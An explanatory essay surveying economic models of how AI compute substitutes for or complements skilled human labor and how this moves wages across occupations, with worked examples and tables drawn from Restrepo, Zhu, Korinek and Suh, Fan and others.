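These arguments leave open how much compute it takes to replace a person. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* tries to estimate this with an interactive model. Its author built the model after a discussion with Seb Krier of Google DeepMind about what will matter most for jobs.

The model covers only cognitive work, which it divides into five tiers of difficulty. Users choose how much of each tier AI can do now and eventually, how quickly it gets there, how much compute is available, and how much new demand cheap work creates. Only 20% of workers can do expert work, and 5% can do frontier work. Where AI can do a task more cheaply than a person, no one hires a person for it.

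The table shows how many tokens the model assumes for one hour of human work in each tier. The author puts the compute for a million tokens at 10^17 to 10^18 operations. An H100 running at full speed does about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. Together, these figures give the chip time for each tier and its cost at October's rent of $2.74 an hour.

| Tier | Tokens per human hour | H100-hours | Rent |
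|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100,000 | 0.003–0.03 | 1–8 cents |
| Standard | 1 million | 0.03–0.3 | 8–76 cents |
| Complex | 10 million | 0.3–3 | $0.76–$7.60 |
| Expert | 100 million | 3–30 | $7.60–$76 |
| Frontier | 10 billion | 280–2,800 | $760–$7,600 |

Real chips run well below full speed, so actual costs would be higher, although the model also assumes efficiency improves over time. The author admits to having "mostly pulled" the token counts "out of thin air and intuition" and describes the model as an intuition pump, not a forecast.

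In one scenario, employment in 2030 is 28% below its baseline. Pay in the lower tiers faces downward pressure, while pay in the higher tiers has risen because AI creates more demand for that work. By 2040, people can no longer compete for simple tasks. Total work has grown 4.5-fold, but that isn't enough to keep pay high in the jobs where people still have an advantage.

In a gentler scenario, AI does about a seventh of all hours of work in 2030, and pay rises in the bottom tiers. By 2040 AI does most of the work, yet everyone who wants a job has one and wages are still rising. In the harshest of the three scenarios, almost no human workers are left by 2034. Cognitive work takes a noticeable share of the available compute only in that scenario, and even then most of the compute is free for other uses.

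The author concludes that capability limits AI's effect on jobs much more than compute does. Compute would become the limit only if there were many extremely valuable tasks that needed enormous amounts of it.

This conclusion depends heavily on the token counts. If an hour of work took one chip-hour, OpenAI's stock of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, running around the clock, could do the work of 5 million people on eight-hour days. It could replace between 180,000 and 1.8 million people doing expert work, and fewer than 20,000 doing frontier work. One test used token counts 1,000 times higher, at which even an hour of standard work would cost $80 to $760 at current rents.

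There is also a gap between the model's result and Smith's argument. Compute left over from cognitive workers' jobs may have other uses. If its owners can earn $40 an hour from training new models or generating video, an engineering firm still has to pay $40 an hour to use it. The author acknowledges that strong demand could push prices above the production costs in the model. For the engineer, the value of those other uses matters more than the amount of leftover compute, which is only a rough guide to that value.

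### Tasks that can't be separated

Krier objected that the model treats tasks as separable, when the tasks in a job often depend on one another. Economists call this an O-ring problem, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a job has five steps, a person does each step at 90% quality, and the quality of the result is the product of the five. Perfecting the last step would add 6.6 percentage points to the quality of the result. If AI raises the other four steps to 99%, perfecting the last one adds 9.6 points, so good human work on that step becomes almost 50% more valuable.

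Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs of this kind and find that partial automation can raise workers' income because they can concentrate on the remaining steps. They conclude that scores that add up the tasks AI can do will overstate how many workers it displaces. Krier also argued that people and AI would complement each other more than the model allows.

The model's author accepts that linked tasks would make people harder to replace and better paid until AI could do the whole job. After that, firms would still choose the worker or AI, whichever was cheaper. Both positions could be right at different times, because experts' pay could rise as AI takes over most of their tasks and then drop when it can do the last one.

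People can also lose work that they do better than AI when that work is linked to other tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that the cheapest arrangement may give AI a step in which a person has the comparative advantage, because of the steps on either side. Suppose a job has three steps, and a person needs four minutes to check AI's work each time it is handed over. AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and failed work has to be redone and checked again. The person can do the middle step in three minutes, while having AI do it takes an average of 4.4 minutes of the person's time. But if the person does that step, AI's work on the other two needs separate checks, and the job takes 11.9 minutes of human time. If AI does all three steps in a row and the person checks only the end result, the job takes 5.5 minutes of human time, even though the combined work fails more often.

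## Formal models in which compute does the work of labor

In the verbal arguments, the price of compute was assumed. The engineer's pay fell to $40, for example, because a chip-hour earned $40 in drug design. In a formal model, that price can follow from the amount of compute and the demand for all its uses. Restrepo models a whole economy this way and derives a simple formula for pay in each skilled occupation.

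### Work as labor plus compute

In Restrepo's model, people and computers can do the same kinds of work, and their contributions add up:

work done = hours of human labor + (units of compute ÷ compute requirement)

The compute requirement is the number of units of compute that replace one hour of human work, and it is infinite for work that AI can't do. If accounting has a requirement of 2,000, 2 million units of compute do as much accounting as 1,000 hours of human work. The compute used across all kinds of work can't exceed the economy's total. Output has constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output.

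Restrepo assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit and that the compute required for every kind of work eventually becomes finite. The second condition is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It covers physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and even therapy. Replacing a good therapist might take an enormous amount of compute, but Restrepo assumes that the amount would eventually be finite.

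He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Unless the amount of bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, keeps increasing, either the economy stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality, design, customer support and possibly the work of academic economists.

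AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, even where people have the comparative advantage. Suppose AI and people specialized by comparative advantage, with AI making all the bread and people making all the wine. As compute grew, the supply of bread would grow but the supply of wine would not. At some point an extra unit of compute would be worth more in winemaking than in baking.

### How compute moves between occupations

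Owners of compute rent it to whoever pays the most. Suppose it takes 2,000 units of compute to do an hour of accounting and 10,000 to do an hour of engineering. If customers pay $30 for an hour of accounting and $80 for an hour of engineering, a unit of compute earns 1.5 cents in accounting but only 0.8 cents in engineering. Owners move compute from engineering to accounting, which lowers the price of accounting and raises the price of engineering. They stop when a unit earns the same in both, say 1 cent. An hour of accounting then costs $20 and an hour of engineering $100.

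Competition makes pay match these prices, because an engineer saves an employer 10,000 units of compute an hour, which would cost $100. People who can do several kinds of work choose the one that saves the most compute. The requirement of that work is the compute-equivalent of their skill, and for any skill that competes with AI:

pay = price of compute × compute-equivalent

If the price of compute falls from 1 cent to half a cent, accountants earn $10 an hour and engineers earn $50. If it rises to 2 cents, they earn $40 and $200. Engineers earn five times as much as accountants whatever the price of compute.

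In this model, the demand elasticity affects how much compute enters an occupation but not how far pay falls. Suppose 2 million engineers earn $150 an hour and the formula gives a wage of $100. Before pay reaches $100, AI labor equal to about 1.7 million workers enters if the elasticity is 1.5, and about 450,000 if it is 0.5. The engineers lose a third of their pay either way, as long as none of them leave and the occupation is too small to affect the price of compute. The amount of compute an occupation attracts is therefore a poor guide to how much its workers lose.

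Wages depend more on whether AI becomes more efficient at one occupation or at all of them. Suppose AI already takes part in every kind of work, and customers spend a constant share of their money on each kind, including 1% on engineering. If the compute needed for engineering halves, the price of compute rises by 0.7%. Engineers' pay drops from $100 to about $50, and everyone else's pay rises by 0.7%. If the compute needed for every kind of work halves, the price of compute doubles and nobody's pay changes. Restrepo doesn't work through this case, but it follows from his assumption of constant returns.

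Constant returns also keep the price of compute from falling to zero. As the stock of compute grows, its owners can expand every kind of work together, so each added unit eventually earns about as much as the one before it. The engineer's protection, which fell from $40 to $2, had no such lower limit, because there was no guarantee that drug design could keep using more compute.

People who do supplementary work that AI never takes over earn less than the formula gives, because otherwise firms would use AI for that work. Their pay can't keep growing, even if their jobs are secure.

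Concentrating compute in a few uses can protect most occupations for a while. In *We Won't Be Missed*, a set of slides on the model, Restrepo suggests that a few extremely valuable uses could absorb so much compute that little is left for ordinary jobs. His example is science, which he thinks should get priority early on because discoveries make all later compute more productive. He calculates that the best long-run share for science is less than 1/(1+β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. That is less than half of all compute if β is 1, and less than a quarter if β is 3.

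### Gradual declines and sudden drops

How pay reaches the level in the formula depends on whether compute or AI capability limits automation. Suppose engineers can do three kinds of work: drawing, testing and design, which require 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 units of compute respectively. The table shows a possible path for pay when AI can do all three but compute is scarce. It uses invented numbers to illustrate the pattern in Restrepo's model.

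| Price of a unit of compute | Engineers' hourly pay | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | $60 | Firms start using AI for drawing |
| 2.5 cents | $50 | The last engineers leave drawing |
| 1.5 cents | $75 | Firms start using AI for testing |
| 1.3 cents | $65 | The last engineers leave testing |
| 1 cent | $100 | Firms start using AI for design |
| 0.8 cents | $80 | Pay follows the price of compute |

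While engineers are leaving a task, they compete directly with AI, and their pay falls at the same rate as the price of compute. Once they have all left, their pay rises again because AI's growing output makes their remaining work more valuable. The last task firms automate is the one that needs the most compute. From then on, engineers have no better task to move to, and their pay permanently follows the price of compute.

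Wages follow a different path if compute is plentiful but AI can't do design. Engineers then all work in design and might earn $150 an hour, well above the $100 their time would be worth in compute. When someone finds a way for AI to do design with 10,000 units an hour, pay immediately drops to $100. If the method instead needs only 3,000 units, engineers go back to testing, which is now the task of theirs that takes AI the most compute, and earn $50.

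In this second kind of transition, a new AI capability can help workers who already compete with AI, because it gives owners of compute another use for their compute, which can raise its price. If AI learns a new kind of work and the price of a unit of compute rises from 1 cent to 1.1 cents, accountants who were earning $20 get $22.

### Why total pay rises while labor's share vanishes

A numerical example illustrates Restrepo's proof that AI can't lower total wages. Suppose the average worker earned $30 an hour before AI and earns $25 now. If 1% of the workforce, with the same mix of skills as the whole, moves to a zone without AI, constant returns to scale let them each produce $30 an hour again. The rest of the economy loses their marginal product, which equals their current pay of $25. The move would raise total output by $5 for every hour they work. But a competitive economy already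 produces as much as it can, so the move can't raise output, and the average wage with AI must be at least $30.

The proof concerns the average wage, so engineers can still lose half their pay if workers in other occupations gain enough. If land is also scarce, the proof covers only the sum of wages and income from land, so workers who own no land can still end up worse off.

Labor's share of income tends to zero because compute can keep growing after pay reaches its limit. Suppose the economy has 1 million accountants and 1 million engineers, who together do as much work an hour as 12 billion units of compute. At 1 cent a unit, they earn $120 million an hour. If there are also 12 billion units of actual compute, workers get half of all income. If there are 108 billion, they still earn $120 million an hour, but that is only 10% of income.

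Restrepo illustrates how far this could go by comparing the human brain, at an estimated 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, with a possible long-run total of 10^54 for all computers. With that much compute, labor's share would be practically zero. The economy is far from that point. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents perform about 1.7 × 10^21 operations per second. Matching 8 billion brains would take almost 5,000 times as many chips using the low estimate for the brain, or 5 million times as many using the high one.

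The pay formula can predict little until someone measures compute-equivalents. If matching a person took as many operations as the brain performs, the same estimates imply that an hour of work would need between 1 and 1,000 H100-hours. At October's rent of $2.74 per H100-hour, pay would be anywhere from about $3 to $2,700 an hour.

### The discussants' objections

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) admire the framework of Restrepo's model but doubt several of its assumptions. The National Bureau of Economic Research published their response, *Discussion*.

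Their most important objection, about workers' gains, is that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI or other computing, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. If the average wage was $30 without automation and is $45 with partial automation, full automation could lower it to $35 without contradicting the proof. They also point to evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. And if AI's owners become rich enough to control politics, workers might not be paid their marginal product.

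They also question the assumption of constant returns to labor and compute alone, under which doubling both would double output. Rare earths and other materials may limit output however much compute there is. Demand may not grow in proportion either, because richer people buy a different mix of things, such as more health care and education, and some goods are valuable only because others don't have them. This matters particularly for occupations, because the economy in Restrepo's model can expand every kind of work in proportion, but customers may not want ten times as much accounting when their income grows tenfold.

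A third objection is that Restrepo assumes compute will keep growing and doesn't consider what it costs to produce. Thompson and colleagues note that microprocessors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, though the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can make up for slower hardware improvement. From 2014 to 2023, algorithmic progress in language models was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold increase.

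Even so, they expect cost to delay automation for a long time. They cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate may be too cautious for language models, since the cost of a given level of performance has recently fallen about 13-fold a year. They think that in practice compute will limit automation in some tasks and capability will limit it in others. In that case, some skilled workers' wages would decline gradually, as in the table, while others' would drop suddenly from $150.

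Their objection about AGI itself is less serious. They doubt that compute can replace athletes, because fans care about human struggle. But they add that output could still grow without limit if AI did enough of the other work, so most of Restrepo's results would still hold.

### Zhu's ceiling on wages

Zhu derived the ceiling on pay, λ × k × r, in a May 2026 position paper. If a paralegal reviews contracts twice as fast as AI, one human hour matches two AI hours (λ = 2). If each AI hour needs one H100-hour (k = 1) and renting an H100 costs $2 an hour (r = $2), the law firm can get the paralegal's hour of work from AI for $4, so it won't pay the paralegal more than that. If the firm uses both on the same task, the paralegal's hourly pay must be exactly $4, since otherwise the firm would switch entirely to the cheaper one.

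Zhu estimates the wage ceiling for frontier models at $1 to $10 an hour, using 2024 and 2025 rents of $2 to $5 per H100-hour. For small models that need a twentieth of an H100-hour, the estimate is 5 to 20 cents an hour at a rent of $2.

Rents have since moved in both directions. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists hourly rates from $1.49 to $6.98, with Amazon charging $5.97 for capacity reserved in advance. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) puts most on-demand rates between $2 and $7, though a few reach $12.29. The table applies Zhu's formula to these prices and keeps his assumption that each AI hour uses one H100-hour.

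| Rent per H100-hour | AI twice as productive as a person | Equally productive | Person twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (Zhu's low value) | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| $5.00 (Zhu's high value) | $2.50 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $1.18 | $2.35 | $4.70 |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $1.37 | $2.74 | $5.48 |
| $5.97 (Amazon, October 2026) | $2.99 | $5.97 | $11.94 |
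| $7.00 (top of the usual range, 2026) | $3.50 | $7.00 | $14.00 |

With rents of $2 to $7, the ceiling is $1 to $14 an hour, so the update changes little. The value of k is a bigger source of uncertainty. Zhu thinks an hour of senior knowledge work could take 0.5 to 2 H100-hours, which widens the 2026 range to $0.50–$28. If expert work takes 3 to 30 H100-hours, as assumed in the five-tier model of cognitive work, the ceiling would be near or above what many professionals earn.

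The ceiling is less strict if AI and people are imperfect substitutes, because human pay then also depends on how many AI hours firms use for each human hour. Suppose the cost of an AI hour halves and firms respond by using twice as many for each human hour. With a substitution elasticity of 2, human pay falls by 29%. If firms use four times as many, pay doesn't fall, because the extra AI work makes each human hour more valuable. With an elasticity of 10, pay falls by more than 40% in both cases.

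Zhu's formula looks like Restrepo's, with λ × k as the compute requirement, but Zhu takes the rent on compute from the market while Restrepo derives it, so their predictions differ when AI becomes more efficient. Zhu notes that if k keeps shrinking and the rent stays the same, the wage ceiling falls toward zero. In Restrepo's model, an efficiency gain in every kind of work raises the rent by enough to leave pay unchanged. Zhu's prediction is more likely to hold for an occupation in which AI is improving unusually fast, because a single occupation has little effect on the rent.

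A fixed rent is also a poor assumption when the supply of AI grows. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI is a perfect substitute for labor, and adding more of it lowers both wages and the rent on AI. The link between wages and the price of AI may be temporary, however. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, pay for substitutable workers equals the price of AI only during the transition. Afterward, AI costs less than these workers would in their old jobs, and all of them work on building AI.

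The two formulas also treat occupations with several tasks differently. Zhu compares a junior paralegal, who spends about 80% of the time on work AI can do, with a senior litigator, who spends about 30% on it, and expects their pay to diverge. In Restrepo's model, each worker's pay depends on the hardest task they could do full time. If law firms needed enough people to make judgment calls, the paralegal could switch to that work and lose much less pay than one would expect from the 80% figure.

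Zhu concludes that anything that makes compute cheaper, including lower electricity prices and competition among chipmakers, lowers the wage ceiling, and that a tax on compute raises it. But this applies only to workers who compete with AI. In Restrepo's model, when compute is the constraint, a larger supply lowers its price and raises total wages, because workers whose tasks AI hasn't taken over gain more than the others lose.

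### Who gains by level of knowledge

Restrepo and Zhu treat skills as different kinds of work, whereas Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, rank people by how much they know. Someone with knowledge of 0.6 can solve 60% of the problems that come up at work. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who try each problem first, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help with the problems workers can't solve. Each question takes up some of a solver's time, so a solver can support a larger team if its members know more and ask fewer questions.

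In this model, AI turns each unit of compute into an agent with a fixed level of knowledge, which can do everything a person with that knowledge can. There is more compute than people can work with, so some agents work alone. If an agent solves 42.5% of problems alone and each solution is worth 1, it earns 0.425. By the equal-value rule, firms that want compute for anything else have to pay the same, so the rent on a unit of compute equals the share of problems that AI solves alone.

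The table shows pay in their main example, in which knowledge is spread evenly over the population and answering a question takes half as long as attempting a problem.

| Problems a person can solve alone | Pay before AI | Pay if AI solves 42.5% | Pay if AI solves 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 42.5% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

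People with the same knowledge as AI always lose, because AI is a perfect copy of them and firms can rent as many copies as they want. The most knowledgeable people always gain in this example, because they can supervise a team of AI agents for less than a team of people would cost. The least knowledgeable lose when AI is basic, because it competes with them and the best problem solvers leave to supervise AI. They gain when AI is advanced enough to help them.

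The person who can solve 85% of problems is the most instructive case for skilled workers. This person's pay rises by almost half while AI is far behind, but falls to 15% below its original level once AI catches up. A profession could therefore benefit greatly from AI for years and still see its pay fall later.

Wages also depend on whether AI can work autonomously. If it can only give advice, spare compute produces nothing, so the rent on compute falls to zero and the least knowledgeable workers get the full benefit of AI's help. In the 85% example, their pay rises to 0.85, compared with 0.43 if AI can work alone. The most knowledgeable workers prefer autonomous AI, and total output is higher with it.

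Total labor income rises in this model for a reason similar to Restrepo's. Firms could always have AI work alone, so they combine it with people only if that produces more. This holds only if there are more problems worth solving than people and AI can handle together. If compute becomes so plentiful that AI runs out of problems, everyone who knows less than AI loses their job. If AI can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people lose out too.

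### Wages that rise and then fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the effects of automating more and more tasks. It ranks tasks by how much compute they need. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others. In the basic model, compute is part of a single stock of capital that firms can use for any automated task.

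Automation raises output by letting plentiful capital do more tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes each hour of their work less valuable. The first effect on wages is stronger early on, and the second is stronger later. The table shows the wage as a multiple of its level without automation, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

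| Share of tasks automated | Equal amounts of capital and labor | Ten times as much capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.46 | 1.97 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.31 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 4.66 |
| 91% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With ten times as much capital, wages peak higher and later but then fall more steeply, by almost 80% between the 70% and 91% rows. After that, so few tasks need people that they also work alongside machines on automated tasks, and an hour of labor earns the same as a unit of capital.

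Whether wages reach the downward slope depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages grow fastest, at 18% a year, when firms automate 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and wages collapse if firms automate more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. In a scenario with full automation after 20 years, wages collapse before the last tasks are automated. In another, AI quickly takes over a large group of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages fall sharply, then start growing again after about nine years, once the capital stock has caught up.

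That second scenario resembles a sudden advance in automating office work, for which firms at first have too little compute. Korinek and Suh model this case separately, treating compute as equipment that works only for the newly automated tasks. As firms add compute, pay falls with the price of compute until no one is left doing those tasks. Pay then rises while the price of compute keeps falling. Restrepo's engineers went through the same cycle when they left drawing and testing.

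Wages do much worse when production depends on a scarce resource. If minerals or other fixed inputs earn 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, even when automation is slow and never complete, because investment can't keep up with automation forever.

In an extension where workers differ in skill, each worker can do tasks up to a certain level of complexity. Once machines pass a worker's level, that worker earns only what a machine does, and people with years of expensive training lose the most.

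### The assumptions behind the four results

In all four models, firms can put compute wherever it earns the most. The models' results differ mainly because of different assumptions about what else is scarce.

| Model | What sets the price of compute | Main result for pay | Assumption it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Total compute and demand for all work | Total pay never falls below its level before AI | Compute and skill are the only scarce inputs |
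| Zhu | The rental market, taken as given | Pay has a ceiling on tasks AI can do | AI is a near-perfect substitute |
| Ide and Talamàs | The share of problems AI solves alone | People at AI's level lose, and those at the top gain | Compute is plentiful, but problems worth solving are more plentiful still |
| Korinek and Suh | The return on capital in automated tasks | Pay rises, then falls | Automation outpaces investment |

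Restrepo's guarantee and Korinek and Suh's collapse agree when wages are measured from the same starting point. In the table of automated tasks, the wage rises with partial automation, then falls back to 1.00, its level with no automation, and never goes below it. Workers lose the gain from partial automation. This supports Thompson and colleagues' objection, because skilled workers today are somewhere along that rise or fall, not at its start. Adding a fixed resource removes the guarantee in both models.

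None of these models includes the decision to train AI for one profession before the others, but Restrepo's can represent the result by giving engineering a finite compute requirement and all other work an infinite one. Compute then has no second use, so the equal-value rule doesn't apply and engineers' pay again depends on the demand elasticity. Suppose 2 million engineers earn $150, the elasticity is 1.5, and there is enough compute to match 1 million of them. Their pay falls to about $114. If the stock of compute grows tenfold, it falls to $45. If AI then learns to do other work and the owners of compute can get 1 cent a unit for it there, they move compute out of engineering until engineers' pay rises to $100.

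## Estimated models: how AI in one occupation moves pay there and elsewhere

When AI is a perfect substitute for engineers, more AI labor lowers their pay at any demand elasticity. But most occupations still need people to work alongside AI, and in those occupations cheaper AI can raise or lower pay. Several economists have built models to estimate the direction and size of the effect. They use past data to measure how readily workers change occupations, then simulate the arrival of AI.

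### Three elasticities and one formula

In *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, Carpena and Galle (2026) treat AI as a machine that each occupation combines with labor. Pay then depends on the elasticities of substitution, demand and reallocation, as in the example of the million AI workers.

The effect on labor demand follows in a few steps. Suppose machines make up a share s of an occupation's costs, their price falls, and wages stay the same for now. The cost of the occupation's output falls by s times the fall in the machine price. Firms switch toward machines, so the labor in each unit of output falls by the substitution elasticity times that cost saving. Customers respond to the lower price by buying more, so output rises by the demand elasticity times the same saving. Together:

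change in labor demand = (substitution elasticity − demand elasticity) × s × change in machine price

The changes are in logarithms, which are close to percentages when they are small.

Suppose machines account for 30% of costs, their price halves (a log change of −0.69), and the substitution elasticity is 2. If the demand elasticity is 1, the log change in labor demand is (2 − 1) × 0.3 × (−0.69), or −0.21, so firms want about 19% fewer hours at the old wage. Each 1% pay cut makes firms want 1.3% more labor (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) and, with a reallocation elasticity of 1, makes 1% of workers leave the occupation. Pay therefore falls by 0.21 ÷ (1.3 + 1), or about 9%. If the demand elasticity is 3, labor demand rises by 0.21 and pay rises by about 6%.

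Pay also falls less when workers can move to other occupations more easily. With a demand elasticity of 1, it falls by 15% if nobody can leave the occupation and by 5% if the reallocation elasticity is 3.

These are local approximations, accurate only for small price changes. The table compares them with exact solutions for the same occupation.

| Demand elasticity | Price halves: formula | Price halves: exact | Price falls by 90%: formula | Price falls by 90%: exact |
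|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9% | −10% | −26% | −38% |
| 2 | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| 3 | +6% | +8% | +21% | +51% |

The formula holds the machine share at 30%, but firms use far more machines when they become much cheaper. In the case of the 38% pay cut, the share grows to 73%. Because AI has been getting cheaper so quickly, the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change in pay than to its size.

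### A small boost for every occupation

Carpena and Galle apply their model to nine broad occupations in the United States. They estimate reallocation elasticities from 2000 and 2007 census data by comparing how earnings and job choices changed in 270 groups of workers. Older workers are less mobile between routine and non-routine occupations, with an elasticity of 1.4 compared with 5.4 for young workers, although the estimate for young workers is imprecise.

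The other two elasticities are less certain. The demand elasticity of 1.34 comes from a 2023 paper by Julieta Caunedo, David Jaume and Elisa Keller about older kinds of equipment. Nobody has estimated the substitution elasticity between workers and language models, so Carpena and Galle assume it lies between 0.9 and 3. They choose higher values for occupations where users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude mostly delegate tasks to it than for those where users mostly work with it on tasks.

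Carpena and Galle base the size of the AI shock on an experiment in which consultants with access to GPT-4 worked 25.1% faster. They scale this gain up or down by each occupation's exposure, a score for how much of its work AI could do. In their model, real pay rises in all nine occupations, including by 3.5% for scientific technicians, 3.6% for administrative workers and 4.8% for mechanics and transport workers. The differences are small partly because workers switch occupations. Technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5%, which supports the pay of those who stay.

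In an extended version of the model with unemployment and flexible hours, income rises by 9.3% for people who didn't finish high school and by 8.6% for those with postgraduate degrees, so skilled workers gain slightly less.

We would expect this result when AI helps almost everyone a little. Carpena and Galle also simulate a concentrated shock that makes machines 10% more productive in a single occupation accounting for 10% of spending. Real pay in that occupation falls once the substitution elasticity reaches about 2, while pay elsewhere rises. Cheaper output from one small occupation adds little to anyone's purchasing power, including its own workers'. When the occupation accounts for a third of spending, its workers lose only if machines are very close substitutes for them and the shock is small.

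The optimistic result also depends on the GPT-4 experiment. A consultant who works 25% faster with a chatbot is still doing the job, so the result provides little evidence about AI that does the job alone.

### Blocked escape routes

Workers can limit their losses by changing occupations only if the jobs they can move to are doing better. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, models these moves across 306 occupations. Workers in the model move more easily between occupations that rely on similar levels of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, as measured in a government database.

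To estimate how much more easily workers move between occupations that use similar skills, Fan looks at how employment shifted across occupations when robots, machinery and ordinary software lowered pay in some of them between 1980 and 2010. The reallocation elasticity is 4.8 among cognitive occupations and 2.1 among manual ones, but 1.1 for moves that require a different kind of skill. A model without skill differences gives 3.1 for every move.

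Pass-through, here the share of a fall in labor demand that shows up in pay, depends on this elasticity:

pass-through = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + reallocation elasticity)

Fan uses the same demand elasticity as Carpena and Galle, 1.34. If AI hits one small cognitive occupation and spares similar ones, the formula gives a pass-through of 22%. If it hits all cognitive occupations equally, the relevant elasticity is 1.1 and pass-through rises to 55%. A shock that would cut pay by 30% if nobody could move therefore cuts it by about 6.5% in the first case and about 16.5% in the second. Real occupations mix several skills, and in the full model pass-through ranges from 20% to 50%.

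AI looks much more like the second case. Fan asked ChatGPT whether generative AI could do each of 19,200 tasks without human help, and the answer was yes for about a third of them. The share was 86% for economists and 71% for electrical engineers, but 28% for chief executives and 8% for licensed practical nurses. A data analyst could easily become a financial analyst or a market researcher, but AI can do much of that work too, so moving into management would be safer.

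In the occupations most exposed to AI, about 35% of the fall in demand passes through to pay. Cognitive workers whose pay drops by a third recover about 27% of the loss on average by changing jobs, which leaves them about 25% worse off. In the least exposed occupations, pass-through is 40 to 45%, but it helps workers because demand for them rises relative to demand for others and few displaced analysts have the skills to compete for their jobs.

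The speed of the change also affects pay. Automation spread over decades, and changes in employment absorbed about two thirds of the shift in demand. Fan estimates that if AI had an equally large effect by 2030, employment would absorb less than a third at first, and pay would fall sharply and then recover gradually.

Fan's evidence is strongest on which occupations workers can move to and weakest on how much AI will reduce their relative pay. The simulations assume that AI lowers relative pay as much as earlier automation did in equally exposed occupations. They also leave out the overall gain in productivity, so an analyst whose pay falls relative to a nurse's could still earn more than before.

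These results suggest that the effect of spreading AI labor across professions, rather than concentrating it in one, depends on how similar their skills are. Spreading a given amount of AI labor over ten similar professions makes the shock to each one smaller, but workers lose most of their options for moving to another profession. Spreading it over professions with very different skills also makes each shock smaller, and workers keep more of those options.

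### Crowding into the next-best job

People who find a new occupation compete with those already in it. Suppose 1 million AI workers enter an occupation of 2 million people. Pay there falls by 24% if no one leaves, but by 18% if 300,000 people leave. If all 300,000 move to an occupation of 1 million people with the same demand elasticity of 1.5, pay in that occupation falls by 16%, although no AI has entered it.

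Koca (2025), in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, models this competition using German employment records from 1998 to 2021 for a 2% sample of individuals. Koca groups workers into four types by their wages and job changes across 34 occupations. Two types are specialists, who are much better at some kinds of work than at others, and two are generalists. A specialist who is good only at translating has no good alternative occupation, while a generalist working as a computer scientist might do equally well in engineering.

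In the simulation, AI takes over a fixed share of each occupation's tasks, and workers spend the freed time on the remaining tasks. For example, AI can do 59% of the tasks in computing, so a programmer's output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.59), or about 2.4. Average pay rises, but generalists gain relative to specialists because they lose less when they switch occupations.

In Koca's simulation, the largest flow of workers is from manufacturing and construction into business, law and administration, the group most exposed to AI. Koca assumes that customers readily substitute one occupation's output for another's, so prices in the exposed occupations fall by less than output per worker rises, and pay there goes up. The newcomers gain little from the move. If demand were inelastic, pay in business and law would fall and workers would have a reason to leave. The simulation supports the claim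 that versatile workers cope better, but which occupations they crowd into depends on the assumption about demand.

### When AI changes who can do the job

AI can also let people enter an occupation they weren't qualified for before. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) calls this simplification and distinguishes it from automation, in which AI does a task alone, and augmentation, in which AI speeds everyone up equally.

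In the model, workers are less productive when they lack the skills a task requires, and the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. If being two points short on a seven-point scale lowers a worker's output to 67% of what it would be with the required skill, then AI that makes the task one point easier raises it to 90%, a gain of about 35%. A worker who was one point short gains 11%, and one who already had the skill gains nothing.

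Althoff and Reichardt estimate the model with an American survey that has followed the same people since 1979 and recorded their test scores, jobs and wages. They asked several language models to rate the skills each of 19,530 tasks requires and how AI would change those requirements. In their middle scenario, AI saves about 25% of working time on average, can automate 22% of tasks, and most often lowers a skill requirement by one point.

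Average wages then rise by 28%. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%, almost entirely because of simplification. Verbal skills lose the most value, while math and manual skills keep much of theirs. Degrees in law, political science and philosophy become less valuable, while degrees in engineering and architecture become more valuable. The occupations that gain the most workers are often the ones whose relative pay falls the most, because easier work attracts more applicants.

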